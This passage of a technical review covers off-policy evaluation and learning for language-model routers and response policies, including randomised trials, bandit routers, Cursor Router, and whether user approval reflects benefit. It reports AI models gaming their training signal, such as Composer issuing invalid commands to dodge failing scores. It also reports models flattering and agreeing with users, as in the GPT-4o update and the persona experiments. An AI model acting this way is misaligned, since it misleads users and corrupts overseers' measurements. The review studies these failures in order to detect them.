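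Xu and colleagues name CPO as the one previous use of doubly robust methods for fine-tuning language models. They extend the idea from single ratings to pairs, which Lin and colleagues had left for future work. They also bound how far the trained model falls short of the best available one. One term in the bound comes from the penalty that keeps the model near the old policy. Another grows with the complexity of the set of candidate models and shrinks with more data. The third is the product of the errors in the preference model and the reference policy. In the corresponding bound for PPO, the reward model's error is not multiplied by a second error. Xu and colleagues' bound assumes that importance weights stay below some constant. That constant can be enormous for whole responses, and they clip the weights in training.

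### Fewer, coarser options

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyLift, a more recent method that sorts responses into a small number of types to avoid weighting whole responses. It learns the types from the log, aiming for ones that predict the outcome and that the old system produced in all kinds of context. It then learns which type to serve in each context, allowing only types whose propensity in that context is above a floor. To serve a type, it draws responses from the old system until one of that type appears.

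This procedure keeps the variance under control because, within a type, the new policy produces each response with the same probability as the old system. The importance weight of a response is therefore the new probability of its type divided by the old one, and the floor limits this weight however long the response is. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate values with an outcome model instead of weights, but the floor still helps because the model never has to predict far from its data. They prove that any improvement in the choice of types carries over fully to the responses users receive, as long as the system keeps drawing until it finds a match. In practice, they limit the number of draws and serve an ordinary response if none matches.

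In the paper's experiments, PolicyLift consistently improved on the old system. It requires extra generation, since a response type with a propensity of 0.05 takes 20 draws on average to appear. It also allows a narrower range of policies, because it can serve the old system's better answers more often but cannot serve an answer the old system would never have written.

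## Randomised traffic and fresh generation

The methods so far use a fixed log. A service that is still running can also collect new data by serving some answers at random or by having its models write answers that users never saw. Random serving shows how real users rate options that the router would normally withhold. Fresh generation shows what another model would have written, but not how users would have rated it.

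### Randomising a share of traffic

The simplest rule lets the router choose most of the time and draws an option at random for the rest. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, use such a rule to study how several models can learn from one shared reward. If the router alone would choose option $a$ with probability $\rho(a \mid x)$, and a share $\varepsilon$ of requests gets a uniform draw from $K$ options, the propensity is

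$$\pi_0(a \mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\rho(a \mid x) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten profiles and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every profile has a propensity of at least 0.01, so no importance weight exceeds 100. The log then supports every policy that chooses among those ten.

A random draw also cannot depend on what the user privately wants, so it removes the bias in the reassurance example. The other 90% of the log is usable too if the service records the true probability of every choice. If those probabilities are unknown, as when users pick from a menu, only the randomised requests are safe to use, and the service has to mark them in the log.

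Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, trace randomised traffic to news recommendation and advertising. In 2011 Li and colleagues showed that an analyst can use a uniformly random slice of traffic to evaluate any policy without bias or weights. The analyst keeps the records in which the policy would have served the option that was drawn, and averages their outcomes. With ten options, this keeps about one record in ten. Bing's engineers instead added random noise to the scores that ranked its ads. This costs less because it mostly swaps ads with similar scores, but for the same reason it rarely tries an ad that the system rates poorly.

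Recording propensities is still not standard practice in technology firms, according to Athey and colleagues. Many systems draw an item from a distribution without calculating its probability, and doing so requires a lot of computation when the catalogue is large. The calculation is easy for a router with five models, but not for a service that chooses among drafts.

For that case they propose a less demanding record. The service has its model write two drafts, serves one at random, and logs the features of both. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 requests one draft is candid and the other deferential. Because the service chose at random which draft each of those 300 users read, the difference in approval is an effect of the drafts and not of the users, even though hidden tastes may have influenced what the model wrote. The analyst needs only the probability of serving one draft instead of the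 other, not the propensity for either text. The method requires a second generation for each request in the sample.

The estimate has a narrower scope than $V(\pi)$. It covers only requests for which the model wrote one candid and one deferential draft, and it measures the effect of candour as it appears in this model's drafts. If the candid drafts also tend to be shorter, the estimate includes the effect of brevity. This combined effect is the relevant one for a platform deciding whether to steer its own model toward candour. The estimate does not show how candid answers would do on requests where the model is always deferential.

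### A small experiment and a simulator

Randomising disrupts people's use of a service, so experiments tend to be small. Jin and Syrgkanis study how much one can learn from a small experiment when the service can also rerun its models on stored requests. They combine a large log in which users chose their own model, a small experiment that assigned models at random, and a simulator that generates new outputs.

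Their causal graph has five variables: the request $X$, the user's hidden state $U$, the model $A$, the output $M$ and the rating $Y$. The hidden state influences both the choice of model and the rating. Two arrows are missing from the graph. Once the request and the model are fixed, the hidden state does not influence the output, and the model influences the rating only through the output. The result rests on five assumptions:

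- **A1.** The experiment assigns models at random, independently of $U$.
- **A2.** The simulator writes outputs with the same probabilities as the deployed model, and only outputs that could have occurred in the experiment.
- **A3.** A user with a given hidden state who reads a given output rates it the same way in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
- **A4.** Given $X$ and $A$, the output is independent of $U$. This limits the theorem to a single exchange with a model that keeps no memory of the user.
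- **A5.** The requests in the experiment come from the population over which the service wants to average.

Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average rating in the experiment of output $m$ for request $x$. The theorem is that the value of model $a$ on request $x$ equals

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,M)\big]$$

and that averaging $q(x,a)$ over requests gives the value of serving model $a$ to everyone.

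The proof has four steps. First, A1 makes the model independent of the hidden state given the request, and A4 makes the output independent of the hidden state given the request and the model. Together they make the model and output, as a pair, independent of the hidden state given the request. The people who read output $m$ in the experiment are therefore a fair sample of everyone who made request $x$, so self-selection does not distort $r^*$. Second, A3 lets the analyst use the same $r^*$ after deployment. Third, A2 lets the simulator supply the outputs to average over. Fourth, A5 turns the values for single requests into an overall value.

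In an invented example, a service randomises which of two models comments on business plans. Users approve of 60% of the comments that open with praise and 70% of those that open with the plan's main flaw. Engineers then have each model write 100 new comments. The first model opens with praise 90 times and the second 20 times. If only the opening affects approval, the first model's value is 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.61 and the second's is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.68.

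For these two models the experiment is enough, although Jin and Syrgkanis describe both it and the simulator as necessary. Random assignment makes each model's average rating an unbiased estimate of its value. The simulator adds precision, because each rating then contributes to the estimate for every model that might write something similar. It would be more useful for a model that joined after the experiment. The theorem doesn't cover such models, but the same proof works if A2 to A4 hold for the new model and the experiment included outputs like its own. The analyst could then calculate a value of 0.65 for a third model that opened with praise half the time, although no user had rated it. Real text almost never repeats, however, so the analyst has to fit a model of $r^*$ and trust it on new wording.

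The proof does not use the confounded log. The log can help only by making the fitted $r^*$ less noisy, and it can also make the fit worse. One of the six methods that Jin and Syrgkanis compare pools the two sources by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on the log and on the experiment. It chooses the weight by checking predictions against held-out experimental ratings.

### What the log added

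Their main test used 48 news articles and 20 summarisers, with one stored summary for each combination. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user weighted those scores differently. The researchers also simulated the routing, building both the log and the experiment by sampling from the stored summaries. The table shows the regret, on a scale of 0 to 1, from recommending a summariser for each held-out article.

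| Logged records | Method | 20 randomised labels | 200 randomised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Experiment alone | 0.0170 | 0.0121 |
| 2,000 | Log alone | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | Experiment alone | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| 20,000 | Log alone | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| 20,000 | Both, pooled | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

With 20 randomised labels, adding the logged data reduced regret from 0.0170 to 0.0128. With 200, the randomised labels alone did slightly better than the pooled data. But with 2,000 logged records, the log alone scored exactly as well as the pooled method, so the randomised labels added no visible improvement. The confounding in this benchmark was evidently too mild to mislead a model fitted to the log, and a service cannot count on the confounding in its own logs being that mild.

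The noise is also large relative to the differences. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so the log's size should not affect it, but its regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 in one half of the table and 0.0140 in the other. Compared with that gap of 0.003, an advantage of 0.0042 looks modest and one of 0.0007 looks meaningless. Each run used only about ten test articles, though the figures are averages over 30 runs.

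Using the experiment alone became better than the pooled method when the researchers changed the reward to give high scores only to nearly perfect summaries. Its average regret was 0.0376, compared with 0.0423 for the pooled method.

The doubly robust correction often increased error. With 20,000 logged records, it raised the experiment-only method's typical error in the models' overall values from 0.084 to 0.161. The experiment assigned each of the 20 systems with probability 1/20, so each rating in the correction had a weight of 20, and an experiment with 100 labels had about five per system. But the correction reduced the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.039, because the randomised ratings could reduce that method's bias. In a separate simulation with strong self-selection, a deliberately crude outcome model and 3,200 randomised labels, the correction cut the error from 0.066 to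 0.015. Jin and Syrgkanis still advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

### Conversations

Assumption A4 fails once a conversation has more than one exchange. Suppose two people ask the same model for comments on a business plan and get the same reply. The one who wants reassurance answers "but isn't the idea good?", and the one who wants criticism asks what else is wrong. The model's next output depends on what the person wants, so there is an arrow from $U$ to $M$, which the theorem rules out.

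Treating the conversation so far as the request restores A4 for the next reply, but it changes what is being estimated. The stored history contains the old model's answers and the user's reactions to them, so rerunning a new model at turn five shows how it would continue a conversation begun with the old model, not how the conversation would have gone with the new model from the start.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, found that in 58.7% of turns from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, removing the earlier turns lowered a model-judged quality score by at least three points out of ten. Covering every sequence of model choices was impossible, since five models and ten turns give $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, so they trained their router on answers that all the candidate models wrote to the same recorded history.

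Their platform offers two tests. In static replay, every router receives the same recorded requests. In interactive sessions, a simulated user reads each reply and writes the next request, so a reply that asks for clarification can lead to a different conversation from one that finishes the task. These sessions include the user reactions that replay lacks, but the reactions are simulated. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding model, write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is "much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it".

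Model choices after the first can matter a good deal. *Response-Informed Value Estimation for Cost-Aware Multi-Turn LLM Routing* (2026) examined 59 multi-turn tasks in which its router switched models partway through. Keeping the first model throughout reduced successes from 50 to 43, though it also cut costs by 17.5%. Scoring only the first choice would not have revealed the difference, because both policies began with the same model.

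Randomising every turn means multiplying the weights across turns. If a coin picks between two models at each of ten turns, only one conversation in 1,024 follows any given sequence of models. It is usually better to assign a whole conversation, or a whole user, to one policy and measure the outcome at the end. The follow-up requests are then real reactions to that policy's answers, and the analyst doesn't need A4. But a ten-turn conversation then counts as only one observation.

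### Cursor Router

Cursor's router for programmers combines logged data with live tests. When Cursor launched it on July 22, 2026, the company said it had trained the router on more than 600,000 live requests and tested it on millions more. All the performance figures come from Cursor.

That August, O'Keefe and Volkov explained the system in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*. The training data consist of turns "sampled across a range of models", each with its cost and an inferred measure of success. Cursor counts a turn as satisfactory if the developer moves on to the next task, and counts it against the model if the developer corrects the agent. A predictor called Compass uses the request and recent context to estimate whether the developer will be satisfied. The turns it rated most likely to succeed got a positive signal 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those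 it rated least likely.

The router sends turns that look easy to Grok, a cheaper model. For other turns, it looks up which leading model has done best on that kind of work. A model qualifies only if its record beats Grok's with roughly 75% confidence. An optimiser then picks the mix with the largest expected gain within a budget.

Some turns fail whichever model answers, so a low Compass score is not a reason to pay for a better one. The second stage estimates where a better model helps, but its threshold is so lenient that a model no better than the cheap one would pass a quarter of the time by luck. The optimiser would then favour the models with the luckiest records. Cursor guards against this winner's curse by tuning its policies with cross-validation, screening them on held-out data and testing the survivors on live traffic. The live tests also capture costs that offline estimates miss.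 For example, a provider charges less for text its model has just processed, and switching models mid-conversation loses that discount.

At launch, Cursor reported that user satisfaction with its Intelligence mode was close to that with Claude Fable 5, an expensive Anthropic model, at about 60% lower cost. By August, O'Keefe and Volkov reported that satisfaction was higher than with Fable, at 68% lower cost.

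Neither post explains how Cursor assigned models to the turns in its training data. If Cursor assigned them at random, the comparison between models within each kind of work is sound. But about 60% of Cursor's developers use one model for nearly everything. If their turns are in the data, a comparison of two models is partly a comparison of two groups of developers, who may differ in how quickly they complain. Cursor also doesn't report propensities, margins of error, or whether it assigned requests, conversations or users in its live tests.

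The live tests make this omission less serious, since a win in a properly randomised test is valid however the policy was developed. Confounded training data may have led the designers to overlook a better policy, but it would not make a bad one look good in the test. Outsiders, however, have to trust that the test was properly randomised, and Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. Cursor's *Changelog* lists Grok 4.5 as a required option. *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, a news digest from June, reported that SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, was going ahead with a 60-billion-dollar purchase of Cursor.

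### Learning while serving

An online learner experiments while serving requests. For each request, it serves an option, records the result and adjusts the probability of serving each option. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that a gambler can compare only by playing them.

BaRP, a router introduced by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, learns in this way. It reads the prompt and a pair of weights, $w^q$ for quality and $w^c$ for cost, and samples a model from its current probabilities. It sees only that model's quality $q$ and cost $c$, and receives the reward

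$$r = w^q q - w^c \min(c/\tau,\, 1)$$

where $\tau$ caps the cost. Training raises the probability of choices that earn more than average, and a bonus for unpredictability keeps the router trying alternatives. Because the weights vary during training, an operator can later shift the balance between quality and cost without retraining.

On five tasks like those in its training data, BaRP scored 73.6% on average. Always using the largest model scored 70.9%, and the better of two routers trained on every model's results scored 65.4%. BaRP's lead over that router must come from other differences in design, because seeing fewer results cannot be an advantage. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about learning from partial feedback.

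The feedback was also more complete than a live service's. Wei and colleagues simulated it from benchmark records that contain every model's result, hiding all but the chosen model's. But training went through the prompts 100 times and sampled a model again each time, so the router could be trained on many models' results for the same prompt, while a live service gets only one result per request.

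The best of the simpler bandit methods, which usually serves the option that looks best and occasionally a random one, scored 65.6%, compared with 74.3% for BaRP's method. In Wei and colleagues' own test, a linear decision layer trained with BaRP's method scored 74.0%, which undercuts their conclusion that routing needs a non-linear model.

BaRP stops exploring once it is deployed and always serves its top choice. Its logs would therefore lack support for every alternative and could not be used to detect that one of them had improved. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that operators can either freeze in this way or allow to keep learning from the results of its choices.

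A router needs a steady supply of ratings to keep learning. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that can observe results for only $m$ of a much larger number of requests. If $d$ is the number of features describing a prompt, the paper's bound on average regret per request, ignoring logarithmic factors, is $d\sqrt{K/m}$ when each observation covers one of $K$ models and $d/\sqrt{m}$ when it covers all of them. With 16 models, a router that sees one model's result per observation therefore needs 16 times as many observations for the same guarantee as a router that sees all 16.

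Cursor applies the idea when training its coding model, Composer. Jackson and colleagues release a new version as often as every five hours, so that nearly all the feedback comes from the version they are training rather than an older one. The log still had a gap, because the engineers at first discarded responses that contained an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, since this avoided a bad score. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

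### How much traffic to randomise

Suppose a service gives everyone deferential answers, of which users approve 70%, and wants to know whether candid answers would do better. It gives candid answers to a random share $s$ of requests and uses the rest for comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of candid ratings it needs is about

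$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q(1-q)}{(1-s)\,\delta^2}$$

where $q$ is the approval rate. If the service handles a million requests a day, users rate 2% of answers and $s$ is 5%, the trial collects 1,000 candid ratings a day:

| Difference to detect | Candid ratings needed | Candid answers served | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 700 | 35,000 | under 1 |
| 2 points | 4,300 | 217,000 | 4 |
| 1 point | 17,400 | 868,000 | 17 |

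If candid answers are two points worse, the four-day trial leaves about 4,300 more people dissatisfied, but if they are two points better, switching satisfies 20,000 more people every day. Randomising 1% of traffic instead of 5% would expose almost the same number of people, but over three weeks, so for a single trial the share mainly determines how long the service waits for a result. With permanent exploration, the share also determines a continuing loss. If random draws get six points less approval than the router's choices, randomising 10% of traffic lowers overall approval by 0.6 points for as long as it continues.

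Most services will need more ratings than the table shows. A service that wants to detect a two-point difference separately in each of 20 equally common kinds of request needs 20 times as many, which would take nearly three months at this rate. Ratings from the same person also tend to agree, so a trial that randomises by user needs more of them. With five ratings per user and a correlation of 0.2 between them, it needs 1.8 times as many. Collecting more ratings does not remove the bias caused by selective rating.

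### Values that a service should not randomise

This calculation treats each dissatisfied user as a unit of loss, which is reasonable for deciding how bluntly to review a business plan. It is a poor way to decide how to answer someone who describes suicidal thoughts, because one bad answer could do grave harm. Operators who believe they owe users the truth also cannot test flattery on 5% of them, since a higher approval rate would not justify flattering anyone.

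Defenders of experiments can reply that deploying an untested router is itself an experiment, run on everyone without a comparison group. This reply is strong when the service doesn't know which option is better. Medical researchers apply a similar standard, called equipoise, and randomise patients only when experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment works best. The standard works well for choosing between gentle and candid comments on a short story, but not for disputes about what "better" means. Two people might agree on exactly how each way of answering a question about euthanasia would affect approval, and still disagree about which answer the service should give. A trial can't settle that disagreement, so uncertainty of this kind doesn't justify running one.

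Consent is a separate problem. Cursor turned its router on by default for customers on its Teams plan and hid the chosen model's name unless an administrator decided to show it. On Cursor's forum, a long-standing user objected that the "Auto" setting had changed to a mode that billed at the chosen model's higher rates, and others asked to see which model had answered. Hiding the name has a statistical advantage. In Jin and Syrgkanis's graph, the model can affect the rating only through its output, but seeing the name gives users another reason to approve or disapprove. A service can keep most of that advantage and still be open with users by telling them beforehand that it runs such trials and what they might cost, and by naming the model after they rate the response.

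If a service decides not to randomise certain choices, it can fix them by rule and evaluate only policies that follow the rule, like the earlier policy that stayed deferential about personal troubles. It could also recruit volunteers who agree in advance to receive either kind of answer, but people who volunteer while calm may not rate an answer as they would in a crisis.

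## Whether the measured preference stands for users' values

A new policy may serve users badly even if the service randomises its traffic, records every propensity and predicts exactly how often users will approve of the policy. Inferring users' values from logs requires assuming that a higher rating means a better-served user. None of the estimators tests that assumption, because they all take the ratings as given.

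Four things are easy to confuse here:

- The recorded signal is whatever the service logs, such as a thumbs-up, a vote or, at Cursor, a developer moving on to the next task.
- Satisfaction is how the user feels about the answer at the time.
- A user's considered interests are what they would want from the answer if they knew its consequences and had time to think.
- A fair aggregate combines the interests of all users into one standard for choosing a policy, so it depends on how much each person's gains and losses should count.

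Ratings can be a biased measure of satisfaction because satisfied and dissatisfied users may not be equally likely to leave one. A response can also satisfy a user without serving their interests, as when someone is pleased with comments that overlook a fatal flaw in their business plan. And a policy can serve most people's interests well while failing a minority.

### When approval rises and benefit falls

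Consider again the users who ask for comments on their work, half of whom want reassurance and half criticism. Suppose we could also measure benefit, for example by whether the work is better a month later. For people who want reassurance, the chance of benefit is 0.3 from deferential comments and 0.7 from candid ones. For people who want criticism, it is 0.3 and 0.8. With the approval rates from before, the possible policies compare as follows:

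| Policy | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential for everyone | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Users choose from a menu | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Candid for everyone | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Router gives each user the preferred style | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Switching from candid comments for everyone to the router raises approval from 0.65 to 0.85 but lowers benefit from 0.75 to 0.55. The whole change comes from the people who want reassurance, whose approval rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while their benefit falls from 0.7 to 0.3.

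The estimate of 0.85 can be correct. If the service records what each user wants and assigns the two styles by coin toss, there is no hidden confounding and no gap in support. More data would only make its operators more confident in the router, and a live randomised test that measured approval would confirm the forecast.

In this example, maximising approval reduces the benefit to users only because the service personalises its comments. If it had to give everyone the same style, it would maximise approval by choosing candid comments, which is also the policy that benefits users most. Once it can identify the users who want reassurance, it can raise approval by giving them reassuring comments that help them less.

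A fixed correction to the approval figures would not solve this. If $Y$ is approval and $B$ is benefit, the two policy values are related by

$$V_B(\pi) = V_Y(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[B - Y]$$

The last term is the average gap between benefit and approval under the policy. It is +0.10 when everyone gets candid comments and −0.30 under the router. An analyst who measured the gap with candid comments for everyone and applied it to the router would predict a benefit of 0.95, but the actual benefit is 0.55.

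### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that had a similar problem. The update made the model sycophantic, so it agreed with users and flattered them excessively. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

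The tests before launch mostly looked good. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test, which compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

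The A/B test may well have measured approval correctly. But thumbs ratings helped both to train the update and to test it, so a model that had learned to win approval at users' expense would have passed. OpenAI's account gives no figures from the test and does not separate the ratings' effect from that of the other changes. The account is therefore good evidence that users can like a model its maker considers harmful, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data caused the harm.

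OpenAI's proposed remedies differ in how much they leave to users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised users more control, including a choice of default personalities, because one default could not suit 500 million people a week. In the later account, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, which puts its own judgment above users' ratings.

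### Approval in experiments and real conversations

Experiments have since compared approval with other outcomes more directly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model in four versions: an "objective" persona told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic persona, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline with no special instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, final accuracy varied widely between personas. The researchers also randomly assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas.

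| Persona | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. The baseline and the two sycophantic personas did not differ significantly. A service that chose by these ratings would probably reject the objective persona, which was the most accurate. It would then choose among the other three largely by chance, although their accuracy ranged from 8.7% to 59.6%.

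Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no correct answers, so these results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The personas' instructions also changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If so, a warmer but equally accurate persona could close much of the gap. In a second study, 198 people used the personas for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

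In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured approval and a possible harm in the same conversations. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They were also more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Lower willingness is not always a harm, since some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. But the pattern was the same in an experiment where 804 people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants.

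Real conversations provide broader but less conclusive evidence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments or decisions that depend on their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects had above-average thumbs-up rates. This comparison may be confounded, because people who ask about relationships may rate differently from people who ask about code.

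### Whether to defer to users anyway

One reason to defer to approval is that somebody else would otherwise have to decide what is good for users. The benefit figures in the example are based on the assumption that improving the work matters more than feeling encouraged, and someone who writes stories for pleasure could reasonably disagree. A company that overrides ratings in the name of users' interests may be imposing its own values on people whose lives it knows little about. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI system can disempower users by substituting its judgment for theirs, even when it is meant to help. They also say that deferring to an AI is not always a problem, and that high ratings for conversations in which users defer could reflect a lasting human desire to do so.

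Some people value affirmation for itself. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the user discussions examined were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behaviour, including one from a mental health professional who defended its affirming approach. Another user blamed the same behaviour for their false confidence in a project. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most participants who had a choice picked sycophantic AI over more balanced alternatives because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, rather than because the advice was better. These reasons are understandable, and they suggest that at least some users know what they are choosing.

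However, a thumbs-up is only one of the preferences users express. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. A service that wants to defer to users has to decide whether to follow the values they say they want in general or the responses they reward at the time.

More seriously, an answer can change the judgment that users rate it with. If flattering comments convince someone that a weak plan is sound, their approval is poor evidence that the comments were good. Asking them again later helps only if they have discovered the mistake. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages that Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had validated kept believing them. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction,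 as OpenAI promised, would more reliably detect harm that users regret than harm from false beliefs they still hold.

The case for deferring to users' measured preferences is strongest when users can judge the consequences for themselves, as with the tone of comments on a hobby, and weakest when the answer shapes the beliefs they use to judge it. A service can also ask people beforehand whether they want to hear about serious flaws in their work, and follow that choice even if they later give the criticism a thumbs-down.

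### Correcting preference labels with expert labels

Where experts can judge quality, a service can use a small number of their labels to correct a large number of preference labels. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Router*, do this for a router that chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one. Let $m(q)$ be the expensive model's average advantage on query $q$ according to experts, and $\eta(q)$ its average advantage according to preference labels. The bias of the preference labels is

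$$\Delta(q) = m(q) - \eta(q)$$

Each query has two potential outcomes, the label experts would give and the label preference scoring would give, but the data contain only one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore handle the type of evaluation like a medical treatment. $\Delta(q)$ is then a conditional average treatment effect, the average effect of switching from preference scoring to expert scoring among queries like $q$.

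They estimate it in two ways. Let $t$ be 1 for an expert label and 0 for a preference label, and let $o$ be the label itself. Let $p(q)$ be the probability that a query like $q$ has an expert label, and $\gamma(q)$ the average of all labels on such queries. Then

$$o - \gamma(q) = \big(t - p(q)\big)\,\Delta(q) + \text{noise}$$

The R-learner first estimates $\gamma$ and $p$, then finds the function $\Delta$ that makes the squared noise as small as possible. The DR-learner predicts both kinds of label with fitted models $\hat\mu_1$ (expert) and $\hat\mu_0$ (preference), and corrects the predicted gap with a weighted error, much as the doubly robust estimator does for policies:

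$$\hat\mu_1(q) - \hat\mu_0(q) + \frac{t - \hat p(q)}{\hat p(q)\,(1-\hat p(q))}\big(o - \hat\mu_t(q)\big)$$

It then fits a model to these corrected gaps. Both methods finally add the estimated $\Delta(q)$ to every preference label and train the router on all the labels together.

Suppose that for one kind of query, ten expert labels average 0.1 and 90 preference labels average 0.4. The overall average is then 0.37, and $p$ is 0.1. Expert labels are 0.27 below the overall average, which gives a bias of −0.27/0.9 = −0.3. Preference labels are 0.03 above it, which gives 0.03/(−0.1) = −0.3, also the correct bias. If the expensive model is worth its cost only when its advantage exceeds 0.2, a router trained on the pooled labels would use it for these queries, while one trained on corrected labels would not.

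In this example the preference labels add no information, because correcting them reproduces the expert average of 0.1. They help when the bias varies less across queries than quality does. If a second kind of query has 90 preference labels averaging 0.7 but only one expert label, the analyst can apply the first kind's bias of −0.3 and estimate an advantage of 0.4. That estimate depends on the bias being similar for both kinds.

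Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring rubrics from 262 physicians. The router chose between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 3 12B. In each of 100 random splits, the researchers kept 500 queries for testing, gave expert labels to 100, 500 or 1,000 others, and gave preference labels to the rest. Routers trained on the pooled labels without correction improved efficiency little, even with many expert labels. The corrected routers did better, especially when expert labels were scarce, and the R-learner was consistently best. The DR-learner may have done worse than the R-learner because it multiplies the prediction error on each expert label by about 45 when only 100 of the 4,500 training queries have expert labels.

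GPT-5-mini, rather than doctors or patients, produced both kinds of label in this test. It scored answers against the physicians' rubrics for the expert labels and compared them without the rubrics for the preference labels. The experiment therefore shows that the method can correct one model's unguided judgments, but the bias in patients' ratings could be larger or less regular. The random splits ensured that both kinds of label covered the same queries. In practice, experts may label only questions whose answers are easy to check, and Zhang and colleagues leave that lack of overlap to future work. The method also needs a comparison of both models' answers to each query, which an ordinary service log does not contain.

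### Auditing a judge's scores

A service that scores fresh answers with a cheap judge has a related problem. In the study of thirteen estimators, Landesberg and Narayan adjusted the cheap judge's scores to match GPT-5's on answers from the logging policy. A new policy may write in a style that the judge overrates, in which case the adjustment no longer holds. If $Y$ is the expert label and $f(S)$ is the adjusted score, the resulting error in the policy's value is exactly the mean residual:

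$$V(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(S)] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y - f(S)]$$

Benefit and approval are related in the same way. To estimate the right-hand side, the service collects expert labels for a sample of the new policy's answers, subtracts the adjusted scores from the labels and tests whether the average difference is zero. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy.

In Landesberg and Narayan's study, three policies passed: the clone of the logging policy, the larger model and the one with the parallel-universe instruction. The deliberately unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the adjusted scores greatly overstated its quality. Landesberg and Narayan would refuse to report a value for such a policy until the service recalibrated the judge. They say the bias did not change the policy's rank, because its corrected value of about 0.48 was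 still well below the others' 0.75. But 0.48 is more likely the estimate before correction, since a corrected value of 0.48 would mean an original estimate of 0.79, which would have ranked the policy first. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini scored its own code with a mean residual of −0.065, which suggests it favoured its own work.

A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect, but passing the audit doesn't rule out a smaller bias. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02, and the audit will often miss a bias of 0.04, which could reverse the order of two good policies. The labels also have to measure the right thing, because a service that used thumbs-ups in place of expert labels could pass a judge that rewards flattery.

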